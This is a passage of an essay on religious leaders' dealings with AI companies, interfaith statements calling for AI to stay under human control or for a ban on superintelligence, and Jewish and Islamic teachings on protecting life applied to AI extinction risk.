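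In April 2026, representatives of Anthropic and OpenAI met religious leaders in New York for the first "Faith-AI Covenant" roundtable. The Interfaith Alliance for Safer Communities, a Geneva group that works against extremism and human trafficking, organised the roundtable and expected to hold more meetings in cities including Beijing, Nairobi and Abu Dhabi. *Tech is turning increasingly to religion*, an Associated Press report in The Philadelphia Inquirer, mentions Hindu, Baha'i, Sikh, Greek Orthodox and Latter-day Saint groups and a rabbi. It names no Muslim participant, but it does not give a full list.

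Anthropic held a separate two-day meeting that spring for guests from several religious minorities, including Muslims and Jews, according to Jewish Insider's *As AI reshapes society, Jewish leaders grapple with what comes next*. Kalman arrived sceptical at an April meeting with Anthropic and left hopeful, but he would not repeat what people had said there because the company had promised privacy. The public therefore cannot tell whether any of the Muslim or Jewish guests raised extinction.

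At the New York roundtable, Joseph Potasnik, an Orthodox rabbi who heads the New York Board of Rabbis, quoted Deuteronomy 30:19, from Moses' farewell speech: "Choose life, so that you and your offspring may live." Potasnik said that everyone would choose life, but the choice can bring dangers. He compared AI to the tree of knowledge in Eden, saying that knowledge "without guardrails" or a moral component can be very dangerous.

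Both texts would support a stronger demand than Potasnik made. God forbade Adam to eat from the tree of knowledge at all, which is closer to the Superintelligence Statement than to a guardrail. Moses offers the people a real choice, and they could choose death for themselves and their children. A preacher could use the verse to tell AI companies that their decisions partly determine whether people's descendants have a future, and that they should not assume God has already settled the matter.

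The organisers hoped for an eventual "set of norms or principles" that companies would follow, but Rabbi Diana Gerson, Potasnik's colleague at the Board of Rabbis, said that "Religious communities see priorities differently." One group may care most about children, another about religious freedom or jobs. These differences make a long list of shared principles hard to write, but they are less of a problem for a short demand to avoid extinction, since all of these priorities depend on human survival.

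Rabbi Mordechai Lightstone, who runs a Chabad-affiliated community for Jews in technology, is more worried about how people regard AI. In a blog post quoted by Jewish Insider, he warned that attributing emotions, consciousness and a soul to AI could turn "a sophisticated instrument into an idol". He also told J. Weekly that artificial general intelligence would never "truly be alive from a Torah point of view", because only human beings have a *neshama*, a soul. This is a reason not to worship or obey a machine, but not a reason to stop building one, and Lightstone considers himself an advocate for the technology.

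### Advice or legitimacy

Joanna Shields, a former Google and Facebook executive who helps lead the Faith-AI Covenant, argues that "regulation can't keep up" with AI. She thinks most people building it want to do the right thing, and that religious leaders have long experience of looking after people's "moral safety". Their advice could matter more in AI than in most industries, because developers deliberately try to give their models values. Anthropic consulted religious and ethical leaders on the document describing the character it wants its model Claude to have. If training works, a rabbi's or imam's suggestion could affect millions of conversations.

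But AI scientists don't trust training to work as intended, and no religious adviser could detect a failure by reading the document. The advice also leaves the companies in charge. Jewish Insider points out that they can choose their own safeguards and have to weigh safety against profit. Anthropic had recently held back a model called Mythos as too dangerous to release, but that decision also depended on its managers' goodwill.

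Critics quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer think the meetings may do harm. Rumman Chowdhury, who heads the nonprofit Humane Intelligence, called them a distraction at best. Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, objected that they focus only on how to make these systems good and take for granted that they will be built, when people should ask whether to build them at all. Even Brian Boyd, who handles relations with American religious groups for the Future of Life Institute, thought the companies' interest was partly public relations, though he believed some employees were sincere.

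Baker's objection is the most serious for anyone who believes the extinction warnings. A photograph of a rabbi beside an executive could reassure worshippers that someone they trust has checked the product, although the rabbi has probably discussed only how it behaves toward users. Private meetings make this worse, because outsiders cannot find out whether the clergy objected to anything.

The objection is weaker against advisers who also criticise the companies in public. Kalman advised Anthropic and endorsed a declaration that would forbid the company to build superintelligence. Rabbi Zvika Krieger of Berkeley, a former Facebook director, is in a more awkward position. He consults for Anthropic and OpenAI, and says he is often the only person in Jewish discussions of AI who has worked at a technology company. The Jewish community needs his knowledge, but it would have to judge the conduct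 of companies that are his clients.

### Joint statements by Jews, Christians and Muslims

Jewish leaders have so far made their main joint demand about AI alongside Christians. Leaders from both faiths met in Rome, at a summit hosted by the American Security Foundation, in the week the Superintelligence Statement came out. Signers of their statement included Rabbi David Bashevkin, who founded the Orthodox media organisation 18Forty, and the Israeli philosopher Micah Goodman, according to Christian Daily's *'AI must remain under human control,' say Christian and Jewish leaders*. A summary of the *Joint Statement on AI Ethics* (2025) says that governments, businesses and believers must keep AI safe and "under responsible human control", for the sake of human dignity and flourishing.

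The Rome statement calls for every AI system to stay under human control, and the Superintelligence Statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence. The two demands are compatible, and Walter Kim and Johnnie Moore signed both statements. But someone who thinks a superintelligence could be controlled could support the first demand without the second, so signing the Rome statement does not by itself commit Bashevkin or Goodman to a ban.

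The organisers asked participants to contact legal and policy experts at their institutions and promised a basic course on AI for clergy. Deseret News' *Would your favorite AI tool get an F in faith* (2025) quotes an unnamed rabbi who was pleased that people would "go back to pulpits and classrooms" with more urgency.

Muslims and Jews have discussed AI together since the first months of the debate. In June 2023, soon after the extinction statement, an event at the British Parliament included Rabbi Harris Bor, Chaudhary, the Muslim theologian Ramon Harvey and Christian speakers. The event led to a handbook by the UK Forum for Peace and The Faraday Institute (2024). The handbook's editors thanked Sheikh Abdallah bin Bayyah for encouraging interfaith work on AI ethics.

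The G20 Interfaith Forum brings religious leaders together around the meetings of the world's largest economies. The association behind it endorsed the Pro-Human AI Declaration, including the ban on superintelligence. The Forum's own proposals are milder. In its *AI Innovation and Human Dignity Discussion Draft* (2026), it reports religious leaders' concern about relationships, spiritual life, religious freedom, the environment and war, and asks for policies that restrain harmful uses of AI and support good ones.

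Imam Talib Shareef (2026), in *G20 Interfaith Forum Brings New Vision of Religious Fraternity*, described the launch of a Jewish–Muslim Declaration of Fraternity in Faith at the same forum in Salt Lake City in the autumn of 2026. The declaration concerns relations between the two religions, but it shows that imams and rabbis could still agree on a public document despite the war in Gaza. A joint appeal about superintelligence would also require such agreement.

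### Duties to protect life

None of these arguments relies on beliefs about the end of days. Potasnik appeals to the command to choose life, the Arizona columnist to stewardship, the Rome signers to human dignity, Hollander to a record of activism, and the Canadian editors to each person's responsibility before God. This makes sense for people who want a law, since a senator who does not expect the Messiah or the return of Jesus can still agree that companies should not risk everyone's lives.

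Jewish law offers a more exact basis for these calls than any of them used. The duty to save life, *pikuach nefesh*, overrides almost every other commandment, even when the danger is uncertain. The Mishnah, the oldest part of the Talmud, requires people to dig through a collapsed building on the Sabbath even if nobody knows whether anyone is underneath (Yoma 8:7). Someone who thinks there is only a 10% chance that AI will kill everyone could not dismiss the danger just because it is unlikely.

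Rabbis have disagreed about how close a danger must be before someone may break another religious law to save a life. In the eighteenth century, Rabbi Yechezkel Landau of Prague would not allow an autopsy merely because it might help some future patient, since the duty to save a life required a sick person who was already present. The Hazon Ish later explained that a danger such as a spreading epidemic could count before a particular person fell ill. Neither ruling is about AI, and a rabbi could argue that superintelligence is more like Landau's future patient. But signing a petition doesn't require breaking another religious law, so a much more distant danger should be enough to justify it.

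Judaism and Islam also share a teaching that would suit a joint appeal. The Mishnah teaches that destroying one life is like destroying a whole world (Sanhedrin 4:5). Qur'an 5:32 says God told the Children of Israel that wrongly killing one person is like killing all humanity, and that saving one is like saving all. Both passages stress the worth of a single life, and they might seem to imply that killing everyone is no worse than killing one person.

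The Mishnah's explanation, however, gives a strong reason to treat extinction as far worse than a disaster with survivors. It notes that the Bible uses a plural word for blood when Cain kills Abel, and takes this to mean the blood of Abel and of all the descendants he would have had. On that reasoning, the dead in an extinction would include everyone who might ever have been born. In the verse that Potasnik read to the AI companies, Moses likewise tells the people to choose life for their offspring as well as themselves.
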